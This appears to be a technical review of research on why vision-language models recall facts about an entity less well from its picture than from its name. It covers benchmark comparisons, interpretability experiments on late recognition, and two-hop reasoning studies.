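| Model | Entities recognised | By name (%) | By picture (%) | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the score by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3 | 27.6 | 18 | 39% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8 | 21.6 | 16 | 43% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7 | 20.1 | 18 | 47% |
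| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6 | 53.4 | 12 | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 4 | 9% |

The paper's headline result, a drop of up to 18%, is the largest of five drops and is measured in percentage points. None of the five is likely to be due to chance. Even for Qwen2-VL, if the two cues worked equally well, the probability of a drop this consistent across entities would be about 4 in 10²⁹.

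When Cohen and colleagues asked models to name the spouse, parent or child of a person in a picture, they often got the name of the pictured person instead. The models had evidently recognised the person but did not go on to recall the relative's name.

The table cannot show why some models lose less than others, because the models differ in size, language model and training, and each had its own set of entities. LLaVA-1.5-7B's set was only 6% of the dataset, presumably the most famous part, while Qwen2-VL's was more than three times as large.

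A picture or a name can also hint at the answer. Cohen and colleagues mention an athlete in a French national team uniform, whose native language a model could guess from the clothes. A model could also guess that someone called François probably speaks French. The two kinds of hint have opposite effects on the accuracy gap between picture and name questions, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

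### Food, landmarks and handwritten digits

Ashok and colleagues tested a wider range of subjects, using pictures of everyday objects and animals from CIFAR100, dishes from Food101 and famous places from a landmarks dataset. A language model wrote questions about these subjects, mostly from Wikipedia text. The researchers also used handwritten digits from MNIST in sums such as "the digit in the image + 17".

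A question was kept only if the model under test passed three checks. The model had to name the object in the picture, answer correctly when given both the picture and the name, and answer incorrectly when given no name and only a meaningless picture, such as random pixels. The third check removed questions that were easy to guess. On average, 792 questions remained for each combination of model and dataset.

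The seven models were three versions of LLaVA, two versions of InstructBLIP (another adapter-based VLM), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their average accuracy was 84.70% when they were given the name and a meaningless picture, and 42.05% when they were given the real picture and no name.

The paper reports that accuracy with the picture alone fell by an average of 58.95%. The baseline is 100%, because the model had answered every remaining question correctly with both cues. The figure seems to be a slip, since 100 − 42.05 is 57.95. Accuracy with the name alone also fell from that baseline, by 15.3 points, so the difference between the two cues is about 43 points, or half of the name-only score.

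The MNIST sums make this average larger. Accuracy on them was 98.66% with the digit in text and 31.28% with its picture, but adding 17 to 5 is not recalling a fact about 5. Without MNIST, the averages would be roughly 80% by name and 46% by picture, whether each dataset or each combination of model and dataset is weighted equally. The remaining gap of about 34 points is still very large.

Some of the questions also change meaning when a picture replaces the name. One example is the question of which Hindu festival is associated with snakes. A photograph shows a particular snake, perhaps a garter snake, so a model could reasonably look for a festival connected with that species. Landmarks do not have this problem, because "Stonehenge" and a photograph of Stonehenge identify the same thing.

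### Fourteen models compared with text-only performance

Venhoff and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons in number of models. They prepared 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia, and each VLM worked through them until it had answered 1,000 about entities that it had identified correctly. Of the 14 VLMs, 11 scored lower with pictures than the corresponding language model did with names. These are some of the results:

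| VLM | Text-only score (%) | Score with pictures (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | −44% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | −37% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | −18% |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | −5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 46 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | +8% |

Of the 11 models whose scores dropped, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only 2 to 4 points. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points if the errors are independent, and probably less here because both scores come from the same questions. Each of these four results is therefore weak evidence by itself. The other seven models lost 5 to 18 points. Size alone does not remove the gap, since Pixtral-Large has 124 billion parameters and lost 12 points.

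For the adapter-based models, the text-only score comes from the original backbone, before it was trained to work with images. If LLaVA lost some facts during that training, the loss would look like a failure to recall them from pictures.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored higher with pictures than its backbone did with names, but the VLM may have learned facts that the backbone lacked, since Alibaba trained it on more than 4 trillion tokens of multimodal data. The result therefore does not show that pictures are the better cue. If the VLM would score 58% with names, for example, it does 5 points worse with pictures, and comparing it with its backbone cannot detect that gap. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same VLM both versions of the question.

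### Why 18%, 58.95% and 11 of 14 are not comparable

An invented example shows how much the method of counting matters. Suppose a model recognises the entities in 100 questions. It answers 40 correctly when given the names and 30 when given pictures, and those 30 are all among the 40. It can guess 10 of those 30 without a name or a picture.

| Method | Calculation | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points, as in Cohen and colleagues' 18% | 40 − 30 | 10 points |
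| Share of the text score, as in Venhoff and colleagues' results | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |
| Fall from 100% on known questions that are hard to guess, as in Ashok and colleagues' 58.95% | 10 ÷ 30 | 33% |

The model behaves the same way in every row. The published figures also summarise different things. The 18% is the worst result among five models, the 58.95% is an average over seven, and "11 of 14" counts models with a drop of any size. Five of Ashok and colleagues' seven models belong to families from 2023, while Venhoff and colleagues included several models from 2025, which generally had smaller drops.

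Two of the studies found similar relative drops for the older models. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 39% of its score by name on PopVQA and 37% in Venhoff and colleagues' test. LLaVA-MORE-8B lost 43% or 47% on PopVQA, depending on its image encoder, and 44% in Venhoff and colleagues' test. The questions and entities were different, so some of this agreement may be luck. But it suggests that forgetting during image training is not the main reason for LLaVA's losses, because Cohen and colleagues found losses just as large when the same model weights were used for both pictures and names.

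Ashok and colleagues report that accuracy fell by more than 50% for every model they tested, including GPT-4o, while Venhoff and colleagues found a relative drop of only 5% for GPT-4o. Stricter filtering probably explains part of the difference, and the sums and the questions about general categories might too. The pictures also differ, since those in CIFAR100 are only 32 by 32 pixels. Testing these explanations would require running GPT-4o on both sets of questions with the same filters. Until then, the 5% figure seems the better guide to questions about named places and people, because it comes from ordinary pictures of specific entities.

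### Tests from 2026

All three studies used models from 2023 to 2025. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5, on 30,000 questions. Many of their pictures show several people or things. In one group of questions, the model must use a visual description to find the right one and then recall a fact about it. Such a question might ask where the woman in the green dress was born. In another group, the model must use a fact to find the right person and then describe them.

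Giving the models the entities' names raised scores on these two groups by about 39%. Ma and colleagues conclude that recognition is still a major bottleneck and that models recall facts much better once the entity is identified. However, they did not check which entities each model could already name, so some of the improvement may come from models that could name the woman in the green dress but failed to use her name when asked about her birthplace.

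Refusals may also lower some of the scores. On the first group of questions, GPT-5.4 scored 23.8%, compared with 60.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39.9% for the much smaller and older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-5.4 was among the best models on questions that did not depend on identifying someone from a picture. OpenAI has trained some of its models not to identify people from their faces, and the benchmark includes pictures of celebrities. If that is the reason, GPT-5.4's low score reflects this policy rather than poor perception or recall.

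*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* separates the causes more carefully, though with smaller models: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. A model counted as recognising an entity only if it accepted the correct name and rejected three wrong ones. If it then got a question wrong, the researchers repeated the question with both the picture and the name.

On questions from PopVQA, the models failed to recognise the entity in 9% to 23% of cases. In about 37%, they recognised it but answered wrongly even when given the name, so they probably did not know the fact. In another 14% to 21%, they answered correctly only after the researchers supplied the name. Missing knowledge was the most common problem, especially on questions about plants and animals, where it accounted for 51% to 64% of cases.

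The figure of 14% to 21% is not a cross-modal gap, because the researchers repeated only the questions that the model got wrong with pictures, this time using names. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly with names and 40 with pictures, but only 30 are the same questions. Its gap is zero. Repeating the 60 questions it missed with pictures would still produce 10 more correct answers, but would not reveal the 10 that it could answer only with pictures.

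No one seems to have published a comparison of how well the leading models of late 2026 answer questions that name an entity and questions that show a picture of it, using only entities the models recognise. The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 show that these models still have difficulty with pictures, but not how much of that difficulty is in recalling facts rather than recognising the entity.

### Why Gemma 3 has a gap in one test and none in the other

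Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B had no gap in Venhoff and colleagues' test, though with 1,000 questions the true gap could be up to about 4 points in either direction. But when Wen and colleagues taught the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 people's names from descriptions, it recognised every new description and only 35% of new photographs. Model size is unlikely to explain the different results, because the larger versions carried over about the same proportion of what they had learned.

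A better explanation is that the two experiments counted failures differently. Wen and colleagues showed the model a photograph and asked for the person's name. Venhoff and colleagues asked nearly the same question, but only to decide which entities to keep. If Wen and colleagues had also thrown out every photograph of a person the model could not name, they would have kept about 35 of the 100. The model would have scored perfectly on those, and the gap would have disappeared.

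The two results are compatible. Gemma 3 can recall facts from a picture when pretraining has already linked the picture to a name, perhaps through many captioned photographs. It is much worse at forming that link from written descriptions alone. When Fu and colleagues used text to teach other models facts about animals and buildings the models already recognised, the facts carried over well to pictures, which fits this account. A direct test would be to teach Gemma 3 a new fact about a familiar place, such as the Perito Moreno Glacier, using only its name, and then ask about that fact with a photograph of the place.

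Gemma 3 may handle names and pictures differently even when its scores on them are equal. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) gave models a passage containing a false statement about an entity, such as the wrong country for a famous building, and then asked about the entity by name or by picture. It used only cases in which the model had recognised the entity and answered correctly without the passage.

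The table shows how often the models gave the answer from memory instead of the one in the passage.

| Model and question | Entity named (%) | Entity pictured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, country of a building | 2 | 83 |
| Gemma-3-12B, artist of a work | 6 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-27B, country of a building | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-27B, artist of a work | 13 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, country of a building | 35 | 56 |

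Gemma-3-12B was far more likely to rely on its memory instead of the false statement in the passage when it was given a picture rather than a name. Paraselli and colleagues attribute this to the model taking longer to identify what a picture shows, so that the false statement arrives too late to suppress the remembered fact. The effect depends on the question, and for birth years Gemma-3-12B nearly always followed the passage, whether it was given a name or a picture. Gemma-3-27B showed little difference on any question, but size cannot fully explain this, since the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B still treated names and pictures differently.

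## Why recognition can come too late for recall

LLaVA models often recognise an entity in a picture but fail to recall a fact about it that they can recall when given its name. Venhoff and colleagues think this happens because the backbone identifies the entity only after the layers that would have supplied the fact have run. They base this explanation on earlier research into how text-only models recall facts.

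### How a language model gets from a name to a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL that matter when it completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They first ran the model on each sentence normally and saved all its internal vectors. They ran it again with random noise added to the name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but put back one saved vector at a time to see which ones raised that probability again.

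Restoring vectors had the largest effect in two places. One was the final position in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from there. The other was the last token of the entity's name, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. MLPs accounted for most of this second effect. Restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

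Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out a sequence of three steps in GPT-2 and GPT-J:

1. Early MLPs add information about the entity to the vector of its last token. For "Iron Man", the vector comes to resemble those of words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".
2. The rest of the question, such as "is owned by", passes to the final position.
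3. In the upper layers, attention at the final position picks out the fact that fits the question from the entity's vector.

The test of the first step set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero. This reduced the share of related words among the 50 that best matched the entity's vector by about 88%. Setting attention outputs to zero instead reduced that share by less than 30%. The test of the third step stopped the final position from attending to the entity in the middle and upper layers, which reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

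Later work found similar patterns in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) located the same early MLP site in four models, including two that do not generate text from left to right. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity. For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the best candidate in Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six of 28 layers. When they reversed the Barack Obama neuron's output, the model's recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump hardly changed. The neuron also responded to most misspellings and variants of Obama's name. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models they tested.

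"Early" refers to different depths in these studies. Layer 15 of 48 is almost a third of the way through GPT-2 XL, while the neurons Yona and colleagues identified are mostly in the first fifth of Qwen2.5-7B. So how early a model must recognise a picture probably varies between models.

### The glacier in a LLaVA model

Suppose someone asks a language model which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. The early MLPs process the name and add facts about the glacier, including its link with Argentina. Attention in later layers then copies "Argentina" to the final position.

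When a LLaVA model receives a photograph instead, it has no name to process. Its adapter turns the photograph into a few hundred vectors, which pass through the same early MLPs but are very different from word vectors. In three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues found an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.08 between these picture vectors and the backbone's word vectors. The MLPs that respond to "Perito Moreno Glacier" therefore do not respond in the same way to a picture of it.

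By the middle layers, the model has identified the glacier by combining information from across the picture. But each position passes through the layers only once, so the model cannot send its representation of the glacier back to layer 3. The glacier's country may therefore be missing from the representations available to later attention. The model can still name the glacier if asked, because naming it does not require knowing the country. If the model writes the name as part of its answer, the name becomes input text and passes through every layer, which is why reasoning in writing can help.

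Venhoff and colleagues call this a two-hop problem because the model must identify the entity and then recall something about it. Text-only models have similar difficulty with questions such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?" *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier findings that even when a model correctly retrieves the middle entity (the inventor, in this example), its higher layers often do not use it.

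### Which layers affect the answer

To find the layers involved, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching on five VLMs and their text-only counterparts. Three LLaVA models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE-8B) had large recall gaps, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had little or no gap. For each model, they used 100 questions it had answered correctly.

The method is a fast approximation of activation patching, the technique Meng and colleagues used. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every vector restored. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that testing every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt would take about 30,000 times as much computation with activation patching as with the approximation.

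Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the tokens of the entity's name, or to the picture vectors, and compared the model's predictions with and without it. They measured the difference L with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

L = KL(clean prediction ‖ corrupted prediction)

For each model they chose a noise level that brought L close to 2, enough to change the answer without turning the output into nonsense. They then gave each MLP or attention sublayer a score at each token t:

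score(t) = | Σ_d G(t, d) × [H_clean(t, d) − H_corrupted(t, d)] |

H is the sublayer's output, a vector whose entries are numbered by d. G is the gradient of L, the rate at which L changes with each entry of the corrupted output. Multiplying G by the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs estimates how much L would change if the clean output replaced the corrupted one.

For example, suppose a vector has two entries, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a clean-minus-corrupted difference of (−2, 1). The products sum to −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2, so restoring the clean output should reduce L from 2 to about 0.8. The formula drops the sign, so the score is 1.2, and an output that would make the prediction worse by the same amount also scores 1.2.

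All the text-only models had two active sites, one in the early layers at the entity's name and one in the middle-to-late layers at the final position. When given pictures, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both sites, but the three LLaVA models had only the late one.

This fits the late-recognition account, but the key result is a null result. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, showed that attribution patching can produce significant false negatives, rating components as unimportant when they matter. The choice of noise is also a problem, since Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on methods for this kind of experiment. But Venhoff and colleagues' procedure did detect the early site for pictures in two other VLMs, so it doesn't generally miss picture vectors.

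The LLaVA models had answered all of these questions correctly, so if the early site really was inactive, they must sometimes recall facts by another route. Geva and colleagues' results suggest that attention heads may provide one. In 30% of the cases where attention supplied the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head had the link between the entity and the answer in its own weights. Most of these heads were in the upper layers, where an entity recognised late might still reach them. If so, a model would recall some facts from a picture and miss others, as the LLaVA models do.

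### Copying the missing outputs into the model

Venhoff and colleagues also intervened in the models' processing. For each LLaVA model, they chose 100 questions that it had answered wrongly from a picture but its original backbone had answered correctly from the name. They saved the backbone's early MLP outputs for the name and copied them into the LLaVA model while it processed the picture.

A picture has no tokens for the name, so the researchers had to choose where to put the copied outputs. They used gradients to estimate which position would move the LLaVA model's prediction furthest towards the backbone's. For comparison, they also tried random positions and back-patching, which replaces the model's picture vectors in earlier layers with those from later layers.

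| What they copied into the LLaVA model | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| Backbone's early MLP outputs, at the chosen position | 35% |
| Backbone's early MLP outputs, at a random position | 16% |
| The model's own later picture vectors (back-patching) | 13% |

With 300 questions in total, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 35% and 16%. The copied outputs could only contain general information about the entity, not the answer to the question, because the name came before the question in the backbone's prompt and a token in these models cannot take information from later tokens.

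But the 35% is probably somewhat inflated. The search for a position used the backbone's prediction as its target, an advantage the random placements didn't have. Venhoff and colleagues also reported the best of several layer ranges. And the copied outputs may have made the entity's identity clearer as well as supplying facts about it, so the experiment does not prove that the facts were what had been missing.

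The poor result for back-patching is hard to interpret too. If late recognition is the problem, moving the recognised entity to an earlier layer should help. But in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE-8B, the researchers moved the vectors from layers 6–16 to layers 1–11, only five layers earlier. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they moved them from layers 27–37 to layers 13–23, which may still be too late to reach the MLPs that matter for recall.

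The copied outputs left 65% of the lost accuracy unrecovered. Some of this may be due to the experiment itself:

- Training LLaVA on images changed the backbone's weights, so later layers may no longer read the original MLP outputs properly.
- The researchers copied only MLP outputs, although attention was also active at the early site.
- The LLaVA model may have forgotten some of the facts.

Late recognition may cause only part of the gap. To test this, the researchers could copy the outputs from the same LLaVA model when it is given the entity's name, using only questions it answers correctly that way. This would rule out forgotten facts and differences in weights as causes. If most of the loss remained, late recognition would seem a much weaker explanation.

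### When the entity becomes recognisable

Venhoff and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the model's internal vectors at each layer to identify which of 50 kinds of object was in a picture. They used 2,500 images, each paired with a question, and trained the probes on only a fifth of them, about ten per kind.

In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well from the early layers on. These results match the pattern of active sites, but they are weaker evidence than an intervention because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

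The probes read the vectors at the question's tokens, so they measure when the entity's identity reaches the question. The identity could be present in the vectors at the picture's tokens much sooner. The 50 ImageNet classes were also general kinds of thing, and recognising a particular building or glacier may take longer. This might help reconcile the probe results for Gemma-3-12B with those of Paraselli and colleagues, who blamed slow recognition for the same model's ignoring false statements about pictured buildings.

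Cohen and colleagues measured the timing by swapping pictures partway through processing. They asked a LLaVA model to name the subject of one picture, then replaced all its picture vectors at a chosen layer with those from another picture. If the model named the second subject, it had not yet passed on the first subject's identity from the picture vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a swap at any layer up to 14 made the model give the second name every time, even when the first picture showed a basketball player and the second a company logo. From about layer 20 of 32, the first name became the more common answer. In LLaVA-MORE, this change came at about layer 17 with a SigLIP image encoder and layer 24 with CLIP.

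Cohen and colleagues reach a slightly different conclusion than Venhoff and colleagues do. Cohen and colleagues suggest that identification takes so many layers that too few remain for recall. If so, extra layers at the end should help. But if the necessary facts are in the early MLPs, extra layers at the end would help little unless they also contained those facts. Cohen and colleagues found a smaller gap in a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA than in the 7-billion-parameter one, but the two models differ in more than depth.

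Cohen and colleagues' next experiment makes it less likely that either version is a full explanation. They froze the picture vectors at an early layer, so that the backbone could no longer refine them, and checked which entities the model could still name. When the vectors were frozen as they entered the backbone, LLaVA-MORE still named nearly half of the entities it normally recognised with SigLIP, and more than 30% with CLIP. They then compared the entities the model could name from vectors frozen before layer 5 with those that needed more processing.

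| LLaVA-MORE encoder and entities | By name (%) | By picture (%) | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the score by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, identified early | 44.2 | 26.0 | 18 | 41% |
| CLIP, identified late | 34.7 | 19.2 | 15 | 44% |
| SigLIP, identified early | 41.7 | 23.4 | 18 | 44% |
| SigLIP, identified late | 33.8 | 16.8 | 17 | 50% |

The entities identified early had slightly larger drops in percentage points, and only slightly smaller drops as a share of their score when asked about by name. Their drops should have been much smaller if timing were the main cause. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be available early but not reach the question's tokens until the middle layers, which would fit the probe results.

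A model can name an entity from frozen vectors even if those vectors don't yet represent it clearly. The vectors may only contain enough information to identify the entity, as a photograph's pixels do for a glacier, and the later layers may then identify it at the question's tokens. In that case, the "early" entities were not identified early, and the comparison is a weaker test of timing than it seems.

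### Late, or in the wrong form

Shanbhag and colleagues look for the cause in the content of the vectors entering the backbone. They mainly studied PaliGemma-3B, an adapter-based VLM with 18 layers. At the input, the nearest neighbours of a word's vector were mostly variants of the same word rather than words with similar meanings. The nearest neighbours of a picture patch, such as one showing a blueberry, were patches with related content. They conclude that word vectors enter with little meaning and gain it layer by layer, while picture vectors already carry meaning from the image encoder. They also cite *LatentLens* (2026) as finding that picture vectors entering the backbone resemble text vectors from later layers more than those from early ones.

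This suggests that recall may also fail because of the form of the picture vectors. Early MLPs learned to turn words into concepts, and a picture vector may already resemble a concept when it reaches them. If so, they would not process it as a name and add facts to it, however early the model identified the entity. Giving the model more time would then not help unless the vectors also took a form that the early MLPs could use.

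Some of Shanbhag and colleagues' evidence is less persuasive than it first appears. They copied vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how much the output changed. The KL divergence was 0.20 for picture vectors and 34.23 for text vectors, which they take as proof that picture vectors undergo little or no transformation. But the text vectors included the final position, which the model uses to produce its answer, so replacing them was almost certain to ruin the prediction. Picture vectors might have little effect in the last layers because the model had already moved the information it needed from them into the text vectors.

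They also found that each picture token received much less attention than each text token in every layer, though the difference narrowed slightly near the final layer. But PaliGemma-3B has 1,024 picture tokens per image, so an average attention of only 0.0005 per token would add up to about half of the total. The model may therefore not have been ignoring the picture.

In their main test, Shanbhag and colleagues took eight words from each image's caption and replaced the most similar picture vectors with the vectors for those words. Attention to those positions increased throughout the network. They argue that the model attends more to text because text needs more processing. But their standard prompt puts the caption after the image. If this test did too, the model may have attended to the inserted words because they appeared again in the caption. Using synonyms that are not in the caption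 would help settle this.

The experiments used only 100 to 200 images and asked the model to count or describe things, not to recall facts. So they are indirect evidence for the plausible idea that picture vectors arrive in the wrong form.

### Separate circuits and a shared middle

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B perform the same tasks with text and with images. The five tasks included counting, arithmetic and recalling facts about people and landmarks. For each version of each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that could reproduce at least 80% of the model's performance.

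The text and image circuits shared only about 18% of their components on average. Yet swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer between the circuits caused little loss in performance. Swapping the parts that process the picture or its text equivalent reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen components. The main difference between the modalities therefore arises before the model processes the question.

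Venhoff and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B uses a similar pathway for names and pictures. This seems to conflict with Nikankin and colleagues' result, probably because Venhoff's team scored whole sublayers while Nikankin's examined individual neurons. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so a name and a picture could activate different neurons in the same MLP. Venhoff and colleagues' result therefore does not show that Gemma retrieves the same stored copy of a fact for both. A good test would be to show Qwen2.5-VL-7B a photograph of Obama and check whether this activates the neuron that Yona and colleagues found in the related text model.

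Nikankin and colleagues also tried back-patching, which closed about 32% of the gap between image and text accuracy across their tasks. It helped factual recall much less, adding 0.3 points in Qwen2-VL, 2.4 in Pixtral and 1.8 in Gemma. They suggest that models may need more processing at the question's tokens to identify entities. These small gains, together with Venhoff and colleagues' 13%, make it doubtful that moving picture vectors to an earlier layer is enough.

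Other evidence shows that models do link text and images internally. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models convert different kinds of input into a shared representation in their middle layers. With 1,000 captioned images, they found that LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B represented an image more like its own caption than like other captions. When LLaVA processed plain blocks of colour, the word closest to a patch's vector was the correct colour name more than 20% of the time in some middle layers.

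They also tested whether Chameleon uses this shared representation. They showed it an image with two colours and replaced the picture vectors for one of them with a vector made from the word for a third colour. The model reliably reported the new colour for that part of the image. They used the other colour to check that the word had not biased every answer.

A model can represent pictures and text similarly in its middle layers but still process them through separate circuits earlier, and recall facts poorly from pictures. If a picture of the glacier and the glacier's name become similar only halfway through a LLaVA model, the early MLPs have already added facts to the name's representation but not to the picture's. Colours are a much easier case than individual glaciers, though, and Wu and colleagues did not test factual recall from pictures.

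### Facts learned from new images

All of these recall experiments use facts that the models had already learned, mostly from text. None tests whether late recognition also explains why a fact newly learned from images is hard to recall in text.

This account may explain why Wen and colleagues found that names learned from photographs transferred better to descriptions than names learned from descriptions did to photographs. If a model recognises a person's features in the middle layers, training on photographs may attach the name there. The model would already have understood a description by that point, so the description could still trigger the name. Training on descriptions may attach the name in earlier layers, before the model has recognised the features in a photograph, so a photograph might not trigger it.

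Two findings give good reason to be cautious about this explanation. Wen and colleagues used Gemma 3, and Venhoff and colleagues found early recognition in its 12-billion-parameter version. Fu and colleagues found that changed facts about familiar entities transferred better in the opposite direction, from text to images. A direct test would repeat Wen and colleagues' training while allowing only the early layers or only the later layers to change. If timing is the cause, names learned from descriptions should transfer better to photographs when the model stores them in later layers.

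## Questions that join two learned facts

Suppose a model has learned from photographs what Hana looks like, and from text that her favourite number is 417. To answer a question about the favourite number of the person in a new photograph of Hana, it needs both facts. This is a multi-hop question, and Hana is the bridge, the entity that links the two facts. The question does not name her, so the model has to work out who she is. Language models often fail such questions even when both facts come from text.

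### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included the joined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to join facts. The researchers kept the other 243 joined questions for testing.

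The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the joined questions when they could write out the middle step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B assigned the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other test answers.

The first version of the paper called this failure the "two-hop curse". The current version also describes conditions under which models do better. Llama 3 8B answered some joined questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when the researchers put both in the prompt. The benefit of a shared document is consistent with a proof in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024). In the simplest case, a model that learns A → B and B → C separately does not learn to predict C from A, but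 it may if the two steps form one training sequence.

Models could also sometimes join a newly taught fact with one from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts linking people to real things they liked or used, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, or when it was released, without naming Scala. The model knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of those from pretraining. It answered roughly 20% of the questions correctly, compared with about 64% if it had joined every pair of facts it knew.

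### Why joining fails in text

As with pictured entities, the model must find the bridge entity before it reaches the layers that hold the second fact. Balesni and colleagues tried to ensure this by training the marriages into the early layers and the birthplaces into later ones, but it did not help. An extra training objective that pushed the vector at the end of a phrase like "Russ's spouse" towards "Hay" did not help either. They suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to represent Hay as an output, while looking up Hay's birthplace requires Hay to be represented as an input.

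Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 21% to 28% of such questions correctly, depending on the training method. Shi then replaced the vector for "that person's country" in a middle layer with the model's ordinary vector for the new country. Accuracy rose to about 54%, slightly above the 51% the model achieved with its original facts. The model could evidently still use the second fact, but fine-tuning had left its representation of the new country in a form it could not use.

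Shi also developed a training method that moves the model's representation of the bridge closer to its ordinary form. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about real things, the method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the bridge.

Experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest that seeing facts joined during training also matters. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, an eight-layer transformer never learned to use a second fact that it had only seen on its own. It succeeded after the researchers ran its vectors through the same layers twice. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) got a similar improvement on synthetic tasks by adding examples that map each bridge to itself. Both changes plausibly make the model's representations of the bridge as an output and as an input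 more alike.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered about 97% of questions about single facts but only 1% of questions that joined two facts. Adding statements to pretraining that joined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on joined questions about those people to as much as 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% or 2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to join facts. This might explain why Llama did better with Scala than with Hay, since its pretraining text probably contained many sentences that combined facts about Scala with other facts.

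### Favourite numbers

Wen and colleagues ran a cross-modal version of this test using the favourite numbers of their 100 invented people. They taught Gemma 3 each person's name from descriptions or photographs, as in their main experiment, and each person's number from the name alone. Then they gave the model a new description or photograph of a person and asked for that person's number.

The table compares the results with what perfect joining would give, which is the accuracy on names multiplied by the accuracy on numbers.

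| Names learned from | Cue in the question | Name from cue | Number from name | Expected number from cue | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Description | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Descriptions | Photograph | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Photographs | Photograph | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Photographs | Description | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The model gave the correct number for 99 of the 100 names. If it could also find 64 of the names from their descriptions, combining the two facts without error would give 63 or 64 correct numbers. Multiplying the two accuracies normally assumes that errors on names and numbers are independent, but the assumption hardly matters here because the range is so narrow.

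When the cue was in the modality used for training, the model did not have to cross between modalities, so the loss came entirely from joining the two facts. The description-trained model lost 88 points and the image-trained model lost 34.

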